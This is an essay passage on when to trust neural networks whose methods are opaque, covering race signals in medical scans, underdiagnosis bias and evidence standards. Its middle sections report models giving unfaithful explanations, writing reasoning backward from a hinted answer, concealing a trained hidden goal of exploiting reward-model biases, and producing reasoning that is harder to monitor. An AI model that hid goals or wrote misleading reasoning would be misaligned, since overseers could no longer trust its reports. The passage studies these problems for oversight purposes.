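Networks have found information in medical images that people do not see. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from their scans alone. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random patient from a group than to a random patient outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On scans from sources not used in training, the networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

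Gichoya and colleagues describe a widespread, usually unspoken belief among radiologists that nobody can identify a patient's race from a scan, so race has nothing to do with reading one. This is good evidence that people imagine a human method, because radiologists had apparently judged what an image contains by what they could see in it.

The researchers defined race as a social category, not a biological one, and tested several things that might reveal it:

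| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | up to 0.65 |
| X-ray with information about bone density removed (Black patients) | about 0.95 |

None of the first four comes close to the X-rays, and hiding bone density made little difference. The signal also persisted in severely degraded images. Networks still did well after a filter removed all but the finest detail and left no recognisable anatomy. They usually did almost as well with a ninth of an image as with the whole, and they beat chance even on images reduced to 4 × 4 pixels. The team could not identify what caused the signal.

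Later work suggests that the way hospitals take the images helps networks recognise race. *RadDiff* (2026) examined a vision transformer trained on 15,000 chest X-rays, a third each from White, Asian and Black patients, and concluded that predictions of race rely largely on non-biological cues. It relates this to work by Lotter, in which differences in how X-rays were taken made patients of some races look less ill. Gichoya and colleagues had found that networks could still recognise race when all the scans came from one hospital or one type of machine, so the choice of hospital or machine can't be the whole explanation. Staff may still position patients differently or use different settings on the same machine.

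When researchers train a network to recognise race, its success shows that the information is in the scan. A network that looks for disease does not necessarily use that information, so this result alone does not show that patients are harmed. Unequal results for patients are well documented, though. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier research in which chest X-ray networks wrongly labelled Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male ones. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) explains that this kind of error is especially harmful because a patient whom the network wrongly clears gets no treatment.

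Some methods seem to reduce the problem. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites two studies from 2024. In one, by Lotter, correcting for how the X-rays were taken reduced underdiagnosis. In the other, training on altered versions of the images made networks fairer and less able to detect race. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) instead traces differences between groups to using the same threshold for all of them, where the threshold is the score above which a network classifies a patient as ill. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and ill patients typically score about 0.7 in one group and 0.5 in another. The network then misses far more ill patients in the second group, even if it ranks patients within each group equally well.

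Networks can also help patients by using cues that people cannot see. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) describes a network that predicted from knee X-rays how much pain patients felt, which offered a way to reduce previously unexplained racial disparities in pain. Rejecting every method that radiologists do not use would mean rejecting this network too.

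### Why asking the model is not enough

A language model's explanation of its method may not match the method it used. When Claude added 36 and 59, it claimed to have carried the 1, but its circuit had not done so. Ordinary training doesn't compare a model's explanations with its internal steps, so a model that learned to explain from human texts is likely to describe a human method whatever it did.

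Such an explanation encourages people to predict the wrong failures. Someone who believed Claude's account would look for forgotten carries and would not expect an answer to be off by ten in a sum without a carry.

Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is more promising, because the model reads its own text as it continues and a written step can help produce the answer. In 2025, Anthropic compared some of this reasoning with Claude's internal features. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64, were active, so the written reasoning matched the computation. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to write steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

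The missing trace is weak evidence by itself, because Anthropic's tools capture only part of what happens in the model. The backward reasoning is more worrying, because a reader would see an ordinary derivation and have no reason to suspect that the conclusion came first. These are individual examples, so they show that written reasoning can mislead, but not how often.

In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers studied a version of Claude trained to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting biases in the models that scored its answers. It tended not to reveal the goal when asked, but the researchers found features that represented it.

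Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's because Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

### Strange methods that work

A method can be trustworthy even if people do not use it. The clock algorithm for modular addition looks nothing like school arithmetic, but its formula is correct for every pair of numbers. We can test whether the trained network always matches the formula by running every sum, so we do not have to predict where it fails by imagining how a person would do the problem.

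Calculators are another counterexample. They add in binary with logic gates, and their mistakes also differ from ours. A simple eight-digit calculator may give 0.9999999 for 1 ÷ 3 × 3 because it drops the digits that don't fit. People trust calculators anyway, partly from long experience and partly because engineers know the method and can predict where it will go wrong. The argument should therefore be about methods that nobody knows rather than methods that differ from ours. A network could still surprise us if it imitated people in some unknown way, and a very alien method would be safe to use if someone had worked out its limits.

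Defenders of unexplained networks can also point out that we trust people without understanding them. Patients trust doctors, for example, even though a doctor's account of how she reached a diagnosis may be wrong. In experiments, people have confidently explained choices they never made.

This reply is right about self-reports, but people have other reasons to trust doctors. Medical schools and licensing boards test doctors, colleagues disagree with them, and patients have centuries of experience with human error. Different doctors also make somewhat different mistakes. Copies of a network all have the same flaws, so someone who finds a flaw in one copy can exploit it in all of them. Even separately trained networks can share a flaw. The attacker that had trained only against KataGo also won 6.1% of its games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although it was too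 weak to beat amateurs. People who used the ring strategy by hand have beaten several other top programs. A second opinion from a similar network may therefore be less useful than one from a second doctor.

### Checking the answer instead of the method

For some tasks, people can ignore the method because they can check each result. This works when checking is much easier than finding the answer. It may take a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 is right. The matrix multiplication schemes from AlphaEvolve and the proofs that Lean verifies are also much easier to check than to find. A wrong answer wastes some time but does no other harm, because it fails the check.

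The check has to cover everything people want from the answer. For a sorted list, it must confirm that the items are in order and that none are missing or added. The test that GenProg passed with an empty list covered only the order. Tests of computer code are often incomplete in a similar way, because they can find errors but seldom rule them out.

Most Go moves cannot be checked with certainty. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2024) used an exact solver, a program that can find the best move with certainty, but such solvers exist only for small boards and for endgames that split into separate regions. Their solver could handle endgame puzzles with solutions more than 60 moves long. In the middle of a full-sized game, the best available check is another strong program, which may make the same mistake.

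A network's diagnosis is easier to check when it finds disease than when it doesn't. If the network flags a tumour, doctors can order a further scan or take a tissue sample. If it classifies a patient as healthy, there may be no follow-up, and an error may not come to light until the patient gets worse. The same network can therefore be fairly safe for pointing out things a radiologist might have missed but risky for deciding which scans a radiologist can skip.

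For other tasks, nobody can check the answer soon enough for the check to be useful. A forecast of next year's sales can be wrong for a year before anyone knows. Advice on a one-time decision may never be tested, because nobody finds out what the alternative would have led to.

### Which evidence suits which use

How much evidence is needed to trust a network for a particular use depends on whether people can catch its errors, whether its inputs will change, and whether anyone gains from making it fail. The network's average performance doesn't show whether any of these is true.

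| Use | Evidence that would justify trust |
|---|---|
| Someone can check every answer cheaply | The check itself |
| There are few possible inputs | A run over all of them |
| Inputs stay like those in the tests, and occasional errors are tolerable | Error rates on a random sample, reported separately for different groups |
| The system moves to a new setting | New tests in that setting, and experiments that show which cues it relies on |
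| Someone may try to make it fail | Repeated attacks by people who can train against it |
| An undetected error would be disastrous | A proof, or an account of the method that has survived attempts to break it |

By these standards, a Go student has good reason to learn from KataGo, since its advice is excellent in nearly every game she will play, but she has no grounds to expect it to beat an opponent who knows about rings. A hospital that buys an X-ray network needs results from its own machines and patients, much as Thompson's circuit needed testing on another part of the chip. Even with good results, the hospital would not know how the network will perform after a scanner is replaced, so it would have to test again or know that the network does not rely on which scanner took the image.

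Understanding the method matters most in the last three rows, where the record of past answers is a poor guide. Even partial understanding is useful. If researchers know that a network attends to the markings on an X-ray film, they can predict one kind of failure and confirm it by removing the markings. But partial understanding can reveal only particular dangers. Ruling out the rest would require something like the compact proofs described earlier, which so far cover only very small networks. Until someone extends such guarantees to large models, the uses in the last row need a safeguard that works even when the model is wrong, such as a limit on what it can do without a person's approval.
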